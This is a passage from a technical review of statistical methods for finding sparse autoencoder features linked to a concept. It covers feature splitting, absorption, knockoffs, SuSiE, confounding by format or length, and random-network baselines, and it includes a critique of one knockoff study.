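Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied how SAEs represent the first letter of a word, a concept that is easy to label without error. In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature that fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L". To detect such splits, they fitted a classifier to the best $k$ features and then added one more. They counted the extra feature as another piece of the concept if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines the share of hits that are correct with the share of cases found. They found more splits in sparser SAEs.

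Splitting changes a sweep's results in two ways. Suppose a feature fires in 40% of 200 texts with the concept and in 2% of 200 texts without it. If training had divided it into equal pieces that never fire in the same text, each piece would score lower:

| Pieces | Fires in texts with the concept | Fires in other texts | z-score of each piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% | 10.5 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.5% | 4.4 |
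| 10 | 4% | 0.2% | 2.7 |

With four pieces, all four would pass the Benjamini-Hochberg cut of 3.42 from the running example, and the researcher would count one finding four times. With ten pieces, each piece's expected score is below the cut, so the sweep could miss most of a concept that would have been obvious in a single feature.

Counting a finding several times also makes the list look more reliable than it is. A list of 20 features that includes 2 null ones meets a 10% target. If 15 of the 18 true features are pieces of one concept and the other three are separate findings, the list contains four true findings and two false ones, so a third of its findings are false. The five features about articles and newspapers on Carlson's shorter list may amount to only one or two findings.

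### Absorption

When a concept is split across several features, together they still cover it fully, and each is usually easy to recognise. Absorption is harder to notice because it leaves gaps in a feature that otherwise seems to track the concept. Chanin and colleagues describe a feature that fires on tokens starting with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81, but does not fire on "short". A second feature, which fires on variants of "short", had absorbed that case. When they removed the second feature's contribution, the model became much less likely to name S as the first letter. The effect disappeared if they first took the "starts with S" direction out of the second feature, so the effect came from that direction.

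The sparsity penalty in SAE training encourages absorption. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "short" always involves both. An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs $w_1 + w_2$ with two activations of 1, which add up to 2. An SAE with a single feature along $w_1 + w_2$ needs only one activation of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, as long as the general "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short". This gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss for such hierarchies, and they observed it in small SAEs trained on artificial data in which one feature fires only when another does.

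They also found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, more often in wider and sparser ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35. These rates are probably underestimates, because the measure counts a case only if the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly dominates.

In a sweep, absorption can make a good feature look weak. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on every female name except "Lily", which has its own feature. Suppose 200 texts with the concept each name one woman, and in 160 of them she is Lily. The general feature fires in only 40 texts, or 20%, so a feature for a loosely related topic could easily outrank it. With different texts the same feature might rank first, so its measured effect depends heavily on which examples the researcher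 collected.

Some researchers are trying to prevent these problems during training. *C²R* (2026), for example, proposes a penalty on spreading one signal over several features. A researcher who uses an existing SAE has to deal with these problems in the analysis instead.

### Different seeds, different features

The random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights affects which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched each feature in one SAE to a counterpart in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions agree) across pairs. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two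 SAEs with 32,768 features each for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in no other. Many of these features had poor descriptions, but some, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had very good ones. A sweep with one SAE can therefore miss an interpretable feature that another SAE contains.

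Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model and SAEs differed, and the criterion was looser because it compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and typically responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the SAE's reconstruction or the model's predictions. A sweep hit on a rare word-fragment feature is thus less likely to reappear in another SAE than a hit on a common feature with a broader meaning.

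A feature's number also means nothing in another SAE, even if a close counterpart exists. To check a finding with a second SAE, the researcher has to find that counterpart, and the result depends on the measure of similarity. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have the same decoder direction and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. A sweep scores activations, so it makes sense to compare activations on the same texts:

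$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}},$$

where $h_j$ and $h_k$ are the activations of the two features. If the second SAE has split the feature into equal pieces, each piece has a similarity of 0.71 with the original for two pieces and 0.5 for four. A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore miss a feature split four ways. Suvorikova and colleagues instead estimate how much of a feature's activation corresponds to each feature in the other SAE, with confidence intervals based on whole documents.

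### Two questions about a feature

Every test so far has asked a marginal question: is this feature associated with the concept when considered alone? A conditional test asks whether the feature still carries information about the concept once all the other features are known. If $Y$ is the label, $X_j$ the feature and $X_{-j}$ all the others, the conditional null hypothesis is

$$Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j},$$

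which means that $Y$ and $X_j$ are independent given $X_{-j}$.

A feature can be strongly significant when tested alone but not when the test conditions on the others. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.99, and each has a correlation of 0.30 with the label across 400 documents. Tested alone, each has a z-score of about 6.3. In a linear regression that includes both, each coefficient is about 0.15 with a standard error of 0.34, so both z-scores fall to 0.45. The regression gives strong evidence that the pair is associated with the label ($p \approx 10^{-9}$ for both coefficients together), but it doesn't show which feature is responsible. Raising both z-scores to 2 would take about 8,000 documents. If the features were exact duplicates, more data wouldn't help, because neither would add information to the other and both would be null by definition.

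*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) argues that marginal tests are often the wrong tests to use. A feature that adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features can pass because it is correlated with one that does. Marginal tests can also miss real relationships. If a label is positive when exactly one of two features fires, and each fires half the time independently of the other, neither feature alone is associated with the label, although together they determine it.

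Conditioning also shows the true strength of the absorbed feature in the earlier example. The general feature fires in all 40 texts that contain a female name and in which the "Lily" feature does not fire. But conditioning does not merge the pieces of a split feature. The features for uppercase and lowercase "L" each cover cases that the other misses, so both should pass.

Marginal tests suit a researcher who wants every feature related to a concept, while conditional tests suit one who wants a short list that leaves out features related to the concept only through other features. The result of a conditional test also depends on which other features the analysis includes, so a feature may pass only because the researcher filtered out a better one.

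### How knockoffs work

With thousands of features, ordinary regression gives no usable p-values for conditional tests. Candès and colleagues introduced model-X knockoffs, which avoid p-values by giving each feature a synthetic copy as its control.

The first step is to generate the copies $\tilde X_1, \dots, \tilde X_p$ from the features without using the labels. They must have the swap property: exchanging any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all $2p$ variables unchanged. Each copy then has the same correlations with the other features as its original does. If the features follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, one can draw the copies from a normal distribution with

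$$\text{mean} = X - X\Sigma^{-1}D, \qquad \text{covariance} = 2D - D\Sigma^{-1}D .$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries set how far each copy may differ from its original. For features with variance 1, an entry of $s$ gives a correlation of $1-s$ between a feature and its copy.

Next, the researcher fits one model to the features and copies together, such as a regression with a penalty that drives most coefficients to zero. The contrast for feature $j$ is

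$$W_j = |b_j| - |\tilde b_j|,$$

where $b_j$ and $\tilde b_j$ are the coefficients of the feature and its copy. If the feature is null, swapping it with its copy gives a dataset that was just as likely to occur, but reverses the sign of $W_j$. The signs of the null contrasts are therefore like independent coin flips. A feature that adds information about the label should tend to have a positive contrast.

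This symmetry makes it possible to estimate the number of errors. About as many null features have contrasts above $t$ as below $-t$, so the number of features below $-t$ is an estimate, if anything too high, of the null features above $t$. Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of features with contrasts of at least $t$, and $N_-(t)$ the number with contrasts of $-t$ or lower. The version called knockoff+ finds the smallest positive $t$ for which

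$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

and selects every feature whose contrast is at least that large.

If 30 features have contrasts of at least 0.2 and two have contrasts of −0.2 or lower, the ratio at 0.2 is (1 + 2)/30, which just meets a 10% target. Because of the added 1, the procedure selects either at least ten features at that target or none, and it selects none if only a few features are real.

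Candès and colleagues proved that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$ for any sample size and any relationship between features and label, but the researcher must know the joint distribution of the features. This requirement suits a sweep in one respect, because unlabelled text for estimating the distribution is usually plentiful.

### Knockoffs on sentiment features

In November 2025, Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to SAE features using 4,096 film review sentences labelled positive or negative. Of the 32,768 features in the SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the analysis kept the 512 with the highest average activation. Enkhbayar generated a normally distributed knockoff copy of each, fitted a penalised logistic regression to all 1,024 variables and applied knockoff+ with a target false discovery rate of 10%. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features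 had contrasts of −0.158 or lower, since 12 would have made the ratio 13/129, just above the target.

The paper concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations, but the second claim does not follow. Knockoffs limit false discoveries but not missed ones, and near-duplicates of a real feature may all fail the test. The study also appears to have missed some real features. Of its contrasts, 332 were positive and 180 were negative or zero. If the knockoff copies were valid, about as many null features would have positive contrasts as negative ones, so at most about 180 of the 332 should be null. That leaves at least 150 real features, more than the 129 selected.

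Enkhbayar also cites the gap between the two groups as evidence. The average contrast of the selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute contrast of the others. But the procedure selected features with large contrasts, so some gap was inevitable. Even if the contrasts were normally distributed noise, selecting the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2. Enkhbayar interprets the features with the most negative contrasts, down to −0.445, as having misleading patterns, although under the theory, half of the null features with nonzero contrasts should have negative contrasts by chance.

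The reported classifier accuracy of 77.4% does not measure how many of the 129 are false. It also probably overstates performance on new sentences, because it comes from the same sentences that Enkhbayar used to fit the classifier. Enkhbayar attributes it to the regression on all features and copies in the text, but to a classifier that used only the selected features in a figure caption.

The most serious problem is that the copies are normally distributed. SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero, while a normally distributed copy takes negative values and is almost never exactly zero. The two are easy to tell apart, so the swap property fails, and the proof that the error rate is at most 10% no longer holds. The paper describes the copies as a Gaussian stand-in for the true distribution, but elsewhere says that its guarantee requires no assumption of normality.

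This mismatch could favour original features even when they are null. Suppose sentiment depends on whether feature A fires, but not on how strongly, and a null feature B tends to fire along with A. In the regression, A's activation strength is an imperfect measure of whether A fired, so B adds information. B's copy adds less, because it reproduces only B's linear correlation with A. The regression may then give B a larger coefficient than its copy, even though B would add nothing if the regression included whether A fired.

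Near-duplicates cause a different problem, loss of power. Enkhbayar used the simplest construction, which gives every entry of $D$ the same value $s$. This is valid only if $s$ is at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, which is close to zero when some features are nearly redundant. For features with variance 1, a single pair with a correlation of 0.99 limits $s$ to 0.02. All 512 copies then have a correlation of at least 0.98 with their originals. If we compare simple z-scores instead of coefficients, a feature with an expected score of 6 would score higher than its copy only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a null feature. Enkhbayar also left the features on their original scales, so any feature with a small variance limits $s$ for all the others. The paper does not report $s$, so it is hard to know how much power was lost.

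### What if the copies are only approximately right?

Knockoffs do not need perfect copies to be useful. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, derived a limit on how much an error in the feature distribution can raise the false discovery rate. Let $P_j$ be the true distribution of feature $j$ given the others and $Q_j$ the one used to make the copies. For each feature, they define

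$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j = \sum_i \log \frac{P_j(x_{ij})\,Q_j(\tilde x_{ij})}{Q_j(x_{ij})\,P_j(\tilde x_{ij})},$$

where the sum runs over documents and every probability is conditional on the document's other features. This measures how strongly the data reveal which column is the original. They prove that

$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \min_{\epsilon \ge 0}\left\{ q\,e^{\epsilon} + \Pr\Big(\max_{j\ \text{null}} \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j > \epsilon\Big)\right\}.$$

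If $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ never exceeds 0.1 for a null feature, a 10% target gives an actual false discovery rate of at most about 11%. But with 4,096 sentences, a total of 0.1 allows an average of only 0.00002 per sentence. Errors in the distribution add up across sentences, so a larger labelled sample needs a more accurate distribution. The theorem also assumes that $P_j$ and $Q_j$ allow the same set of values. Gaussian copies of SAE activations violate this because they can be negative. A negative value has probability zero under $P_j$, which makes the sum infinite.

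The bound describes the worst case, so this doesn't prove that the error rate is too high. *ARK* (2023) cites many studies in which knockoffs worked well with an estimated distribution. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides some theoretical support for normal copies in particular. It shows that matching the means and covariances can be enough in large samples, provided the contrasts also depend only on means and covariances, as differences in correlation with the label or in ordinary regression coefficients do. In a test on HIV mutations, which are either present or absent, the false discovery rate stayed near its 20% target in almost all cases.

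Their conditions still exclude Enkhbayar's analysis. The results for regression coefficients assume a linear model, whereas Enkhbayar used penalised logistic regression. They also require the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix to be bounded away from zero, which rules out near-duplicate features.

*Deep Knockoffs* (2018) tested copies that matched only means and covariances, in simulations with 100 variables, of which 30 affected the outcome. These copies worked well for normal variables, mixtures of normals and simulated genetic data with values of 0, 1 and 2. They failed to control the false discovery rate for heavy-tailed variables and sparse variables, the two cases most like SAE activations. Copies from a neural network trained to match more of the distribution controlled the rate for the heavy-tailed variables.

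The same paper recommends checking a sweep by keeping the real activations but replacing the labels with simulated ones that depend on, say, 30 chosen features in a known way. The researcher runs the whole procedure on many such datasets and averages the share of selected features that fall outside those 30. If that average is well above 10%, the copies are not good enough for these features. The check is most informative when the simulated labels depend on whether features fire as well as on how strongly, because normal copies are most likely to mislead in that case.

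### Testing groups of features

When the data cannot separate two near-duplicate features, it is sensible to report that at least one of them is associated with the concept, which requires a test that treats the pair as one unit. Candès and colleagues point out that geneticists often defend marginal hits as signs of a real effect somewhere nearby. The claim is then about a region of the genome, but the false discovery rate is still calculated over individual variants, which can make the result completely misleading.

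The simplest solution is to group correlated features before testing. The researcher computes the correlations between features on unlabelled texts, clusters those correlated above a threshold such as 0.8, and tests each cluster as a whole. The test can use the cluster's average activation or all of its regression coefficients together. Benjamini-Hochberg then limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected clusters. In the earlier example, the two features with a correlation of 0.99 would count as one clear discovery.

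Group knockoffs, which Ran Dai and Rina Foygel Barber proposed in 2016, do the same for conditional tests. The swap property only has to hold when whole groups are swapped with their copies, so each copy can differ more from its original. If two features have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and are independent of all the others, individual copies made with a common $s$ must have a correlation of at least 0.98 with their originals. Group copies can be independent of the originals, as long as they have a correlation of 0.99 with each other. This restores most of the power, but the test no longer identifies which member of the group matters. The copies must still match the distribution of the features, so Gaussian copies of sparse activations remain a problem.

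Fixed groups depend on an arbitrary cut-off. SuSiE, short for "sum of single effects", lets the data decide how large each group should be. Gao Wang, Matthew Stephens and colleagues published it in 2020 for genetic fine-mapping, which tries to identify the variant responsible for a trait among neighbours that people usually inherit together. The model is

$$y = \sum_{l=1}^{L} X b_l + e,$$

where $y$ is the outcome, $X$ the table of candidates and $e$ the noise. Each vector $b_l$ has exactly one nonzero entry, so it represents one effect from one unknown candidate. If all candidates are equally likely beforehand, the probability that candidate $j$ is responsible for a given effect is its share of the Bayes factors:

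$$\alpha_j = \frac{\mathrm{BF}_j}{\sum_k \mathrm{BF}_k}.$$

The program estimates one effect at a time, after subtracting the current estimates of the others from the outcome, and repeats the cycle until the estimates converge. For each effect, it then builds a credible set by adding candidates, most probable first, until their probabilities total at least 95%. If the model is right, the set has at least a 95% probability of containing a responsible candidate.

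For a small example, suppose four of 10,000 features have high z-scores and the rest are null. A and B are near-duplicates, C is correlated with both, and D is unrelated to them. With the Bayes factors from the running example, $e^{0.45z^2}/\sqrt{10}$, SuSiE would give approximately these results:

| Feature | Correlation with A | z-score | Probability for first effect | Probability for second effect |
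|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6.0 | 63% | 0% |
| B | 0.99 | 5.9 | 37% | 0% |
| C | 0.80 | 4.8 | 0.2% | 0% |
| D | 0 | 5.5 | 0% | 97% |

Benjamini-Hochberg would list all four features. SuSiE reports two findings, one for A or B and one for D. It leaves out C, whose score of 4.8 is exactly what a correlation of 0.8 with A would produce. If the researcher allows for more effects than the data contain, the credible sets for the extra effects spread over thousands of unrelated features, so the software discards any set containing a pair with a correlation below 0.5.

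Some of SuSiE's assumptions fit a sweep less well than they fit genetics. It uses a linear model with normal noise, which is only an approximation for a yes-or-no label and sparse features. It also assumes that each effect comes from a single candidate. A genetic variant can be the physical cause of a trait, but an SAE may have no single feature for a concept, in which case the credible set contains only the best substitutes.

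These methods also don't automatically reunite a split feature. Pieces that never fire together have a correlation near zero, so clustering by activation keeps them apart and SuSiE gives each its own credible set. Grouping pieces by the similarity of their decoder directions may work better. In Suvorikova and colleagues' idealised model of splitting, all the pieces share one direction, so this would bring them together. Summing the activations of the four pieces in the first table would raise the z-score from 4.4 back to 10.5. The directions of real pieces differ somewhat, and the researcher must choose the grouping rule without looking at the labels.

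Groups of features may also be more reproducible than single features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features rarely reappear individually in another SAE, but together they span a similar set of directions in each one. A concept associated with several of these features in one SAE could therefore be associated with entirely different features in another.

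## Confounded labels and the choice of a null

Shrinkage corrects for random error in an estimate. It does nothing about confounding, in which some other property of the texts, such as their length or source, is related to both the feature and the label. The effect that a sweep estimates is a sum of two parts,

$$\hat\beta_j = \beta_j + e_j, \qquad \beta_j = c_j + b_j ,$$

where $e_j$ is sampling error, $c_j$ is the part of the association due to the concept, and $b_j$ is the part due to confounding. The standard error measures only $e_j$, so shrinkage moves the estimate towards $\beta_j$ and leaves $b_j$ in it.

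Suppose a label has a correlation of 0.2 with text length, and a feature unrelated to the concept has a correlation of 0.1 with length. The feature then has a correlation of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 with the label. With 1,000 texts, the standard error is about 0.032, which is too large to detect this correlation. With 100,000 texts, the standard error is 0.0032 and the z-score is 6.3. If true correlations in the sweep have a standard deviation of 0.02, the shrinkage factor rises from 0.29 to 0.98 between the two sample sizes. The factor approaches 1 as the standard error falls, so shrinkage corrects such a feature least in the sweeps with the most texts.

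A z-score of 6.3 passes Bonferroni, Benjamini-Hochberg and Benjamini-Yekutieli in a sweep of 10,000 features. Splitting the data doesn't help, because the held-out texts have the same imbalance. A conditional test removes the feature only if other features account for length better. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal the problem either, because it breaks the link between label and length. When length was a source of pervasive correlation, the z-score $U$ for length differed from zero only by chance. With the imbalance, $U$ averages $0.2\sqrt n$, which is 4 for 400 texts and 63 for 100,000.

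### Association with a label and tracking a concept

These tests correctly detect an association between the feature and the label in the population that the texts came from, but they do not test whether the feature tracks the concept. A feature tracks the concept if its value changes with the concept when the rest of the text stays the same, in every kind of text where the concept occurs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's feature for "the keys" was associated with failure in their prompts but did not track failure.

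A feature can also respond to only some instances of the concept. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents search for SAE features that match a concept, includes a search for a Portuguese-language feature. One agent chose a feature that activated at 34 on a Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings, while the benchmark's reference feature activated at 21. On a Portuguese request to book a table for four, the agent's feature activated at 0 and the reference feature at 27. A sweep that used only descriptive passages as its Portuguese texts could easily have ranked the agent's feature first. In another search, contrasting texts separated a feature that matched the string "cat" from one that responded to cats.

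### Requiring a minimum effect

The simplest remedy is to change the null hypothesis from "the effect is zero" to "the effect is at most $\delta$ in either direction". The p-value is then the probability of an estimate at least this large if the true effect is exactly $\delta$:

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta - |\hat\beta_j|}{s_j}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\delta - |\hat\beta_j|}{s_j}\right),$$

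where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta = 0$ this is the ordinary two-sided p-value. With $\delta = 0.10$, a correlation of 0.02 in 100,000 texts has a p-value of essentially 1. In 400 texts, a correlation of 0.20 has a p-value of 0.00006 against zero and 0.02 against the new null. The p-values can go into Benjamini-Hochberg as before. With ashr, the researcher replaces the lfdr with the posterior probability that the effect lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

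The researcher can use measured confounders to choose $\delta$. If a feature is related to the label only through length, and the relationships are linear, its correlation with the label is its correlation with length times the correlation between length and label, so it cannot exceed the correlation between length and label. In the example that limit is 0.2. With several confounders, the researcher can predict the label from all of them by linear regression and use the correlation between predicted and actual labels as $\delta$.

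This limit can be too high to be useful. If all the texts with the concept come from one website and all the others from another, the limit is 1. A minimum correlation also excludes rare features. If half the texts have the concept, a feature that fires in 1% of all texts, and only where the concept is present, has a correlation of 0.10 with the label. No threshold protects against a strong unmeasured confounder.

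### Matched texts

A better remedy is to compare texts that differ in the concept and agree in everything else that might matter. Suppose a feature responds only to bulleted lists, and 80% of the texts with the concept are lists, compared with 20% of the others. It might fire in these numbers of texts:

| Format | Texts with the concept | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 80 of 160 | 20 of 40 |
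| Prose | 2 of 40 | 8 of 160 |
| All | 82 of 200 | 28 of 200 |

Overall, the feature fires 27 percentage points more often in texts with the concept (z = 6.3), but within each format the difference is zero. The researcher can average the within-format differences, or shuffle the labels only among texts of the same format. These restricted shuffles keep 160 lists in the concept group, so their average difference is also 27 points and the observed difference no longer looks unusual. Keeping equal numbers of each format in both groups would also work, but it would leave only 160 of the 400 texts and raise the standard error by about 60%.

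Prompt format has been a confound in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Test questions usually come from benchmarks with rigid templates, while examples of ordinary use come from chats. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) therefore uses evaluation and deployment prompts in both benchmark and casual formats. It estimates the effect of context by taking the difference between evaluation and deployment prompts within each format, then averaging the two differences.

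*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used this design on open models that had seemed able to recognise evaluations in chat transcripts. The AUROC of one Gemma 2 model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is about chance. It correctly classified more than 90% of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the deployment prompts in that format. Most of the SAE features that differed most in average activation between evaluation and deployment also reflected formatting. The models may still contain information about context, because linear classifiers on their activations kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own answers below chance.

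Crossing two properties leaves others confounded. In the four-way design, the casual evaluation prompts are opening turns from the dialogue dataset MuTual, and the casual deployment prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats. A feature that distinguishes these two sources would still appear to distinguish evaluation from deployment.

Writing the texts in pairs gives tighter control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and match in style, length and topic, differing only in the wording that suggests evaluation or deployment. But a feature for the word "benchmark" could separate many such pairs without tracking anything broader. Sixteen pairs are also too few to screen every feature. A permutation test that swaps labels within pairs cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/65,536, or 0.00003, and Bonferroni at 5% for 10,000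 features requires 0.000005. Bonferroni requires only 0.001 for 50 features already selected on other texts, so small matched sets are best used in a second stage.

Matching can also remove real signal. For example, topic is a confounder for sarcasm, but it is part of what makes a text medical advice. Matching the labelled texts also does not change the texts used to train the SAE. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) varied the correlation between scientific topics and positive sentiment in an SAE's training texts. Steering, which changes a feature's activation to alter the model's output, generally worked as expected, especially when the two concepts were uncorrelated in training.

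### Close negatives

Matching on chosen properties requires the researcher to think of them. An alternative is to search for texts that lack the concept but are as similar as possible to the texts that have it. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test written descriptions of SAE features using negative sentences selected by similarity. They argue that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad, and find that close negatives expose false descriptions more effectively.

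The same idea works for a sweep. Suppose a feature fires in 60% of complaints about deliveries, 55% of neutral messages about deliveries and 2% of other messages. It looks like an excellent complaint feature if we compare the complaints with the other messages, because the difference is 58 points. But the difference is only 5 points when we compare them with neutral messages about deliveries, so it is clearly a delivery feature.

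Close negatives are more likely to be mislabelled because they sit near the boundary of the concept. If 10% of them actually contain the concept, every feature that tracks it loses 10% of its measured difference. Choosing neighbours by the activations of the layer under study also makes real effects look smaller, because it favours pairs on which that layer's features agree. Computing similarity with a separate model avoids most of this problem.

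### Control features

Some confounders are hard to name or match, such as the habits of the people who wrote or labelled the texts. MOUTHWASH, the method by Gerard and Stephens described earlier, estimates hidden factors by assuming that most true effects are near zero. Gerard and Stephens also describe older methods, RUV4 and a version of CATE, that rely on control genes, which researchers assume in advance to have no effect. Any apparent effect in these genes must then come from hidden factors or noise.

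For a sweep, the controls would be features that respond to the confounder but not to the concept. Let $\ell_c$ be the loading of control $c$ on a hidden factor, which a factor analysis estimates, and $z_c$ its z-score for the concept. With one factor, least squares gives

$$\hat u = \frac{\sum_c \ell_c z_c}{\sum_c \ell_c^2} .$$

Suppose three controls have loadings of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3 and z-scores of 2.1, 1.5 and −1.3. Then $\hat u$ is 2.04/0.50, or 4.1. A candidate with a loading of 0.6 and a z-score of 5.0 has an adjusted score of 5.0 − 0.6 × 4.1, or about 2.6. But $\hat u$ has a standard error of about 1.4, which adds an error of 0.85 to the adjusted score. Fifty controls with similar loadings would reduce the added error to 0.2.

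Gerard and Stephens warn that choosing controls is difficult and prone to error, and report that MOUTHWASH can outperform methods that rely on controls even when those controls are perfect, particularly when there are few. Choosing controls is harder with SAE features because their descriptions are unreliable. If some controls do respond to the concept, the adjustment subtracts part of the real effect from every feature. MOUTHWASH has a similar weakness when the concept is broad. Formality, for instance, may affect thousands of features in a pattern that looks like a hidden factor.

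Neither approach works when the confounder coincides with the label. If every text with the concept comes from one website and every text without it comes from another, subtracting each feature's estimated effect before the factor analysis also removes the whole average difference between the websites. That leaves nothing from which to estimate the difference, so the researcher needs different texts.

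### Variation between datasets

Texts from several sources make it possible to measure how much an effect depends on the source. This adds a level to the hierarchy of ashr. Each feature has an average effect $\beta_j$ drawn from the prior, and its effect in dataset $d$ varies around that average:

$$\hat\beta_{jd} = \beta_j + u_{jd} + e_{jd}, \qquad u_{jd} \sim N(0,\omega^2), \quad e_{jd} \sim N(0, s^2).$$

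Suppose a feature has estimated effects of 0.62, 0.38, 0.14 and 0.06 in four datasets, each with a standard error of 0.02. The average is 0.30. If we pool the texts as though they were one sample, the standard error is 0.01 and the z-score is 30. But the estimates differ far more than their standard errors allow, which implies that $\omega$ is about 0.25. The standard error of the average is then

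$$\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + s^2}{4}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0625 + 0.0004}{4}} = 0.125 ,$$

and the z-score is 2.4. Even this is generous, because four datasets determine $\omega$ poorly. A t-test with 3 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.10.

More texts from the same datasets would barely change the result, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from $\omega$. Reaching a z-score of 4.56, the Bonferroni threshold for 10,000 features, would take about 15 datasets. With a normal prior of standard deviation 0.2, the estimate shrinks to 0.21 under the new standard error, whereas it would stay at 0.30 under the pooled one. The model also predicts about a 14% chance that the feature would have a negative effect in a fifth dataset.

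Few researchers will have 15 labelled datasets for one concept. Those with only a handful can stabilise each feature's $\omega$ by borrowing information from the other features, as limma does for variances.

The choice of prompt can matter as much as the choice of dataset. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studied the direction in a model's activations that separates evaluation prompts from other prompts. Directions built from two wordings of the same concept agreed much less than directions built with one wording from two halves of the items. The wording determined whether evaluation awareness appeared to rise or fall with model size, and varying it reproduced both of the contradictory results in earlier studies. Averaging over prompts, unlike averaging over more items, could settle the comparison.

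A feature can have a stable effect across datasets without tracking the concept. If positive reviews are shorter than negative ones in all four datasets, a length feature will have similar effects in each, and $\omega$ will be small. It is better to choose datasets in which likely confounders correlate with the label in different directions, for example by including one where positive reviews are longer.

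### Comparing the model with a random network

A feature may also score well because it reflects the words in a text, which don't depend on what the model learned. Some researchers test for this by running the same analysis on a network with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a December 2025 position paper that the machine learning conference ICML lists for 2026, takes its name from a brain imaging experiment. As Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009) recount in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, standard methods with uncorrected thresholds found active regions in the brain of a dead salmon, and any correction for multiple testing removed them.

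The position paper's equivalent uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights. It passes 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averages the activations over tokens. Some of the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with sentiment at p below 0.05. The paper deliberately omits a correction, which it says would probably remove these results. According to the paper, a harder case is an effect that is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

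To detect this, the paper compares the trained network's score $T$ with the scores $T_b$ of $B$ random networks:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

With 1,000 sentences and 20 random networks, classifiers trained on any layer of BERT predicted sentiment well above chance. No layer differed significantly from the random networks, although BERT's advantage over them grew in later layers. For parts of speech, the middle layers did differ significantly. In Pythia-160M, the later layers encoded the locations of places better than random layers that received the same trained word vectors.

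The sentiment test cannot show that BERT's layers are no better than random ones, because it uses only 20 random networks. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.048, and one random network that matches BERT raises the p-value to 0.095.

### Why random networks do so well

A random network has not been trained to represent sentiment, but its activations still carry information about its input. If it gives each word $t$ a fixed random vector $v_t$, the average vector for a text of $n$ words is $\sum_t (n_t/n)\,v_t$, where $n_t$ counts the uses of word $t$. A classifier with weights $w$ then computes $\sum_t (n_t/n)(w\cdot v_t)$, a weighted word count. Training the classifier can make the weight $w\cdot v_t$ positive for "wonderful" and negative for "boring".

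Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs can use this information too. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, some of which kept the trained word vectors. In a further control, they gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that the input carried no consistent information.

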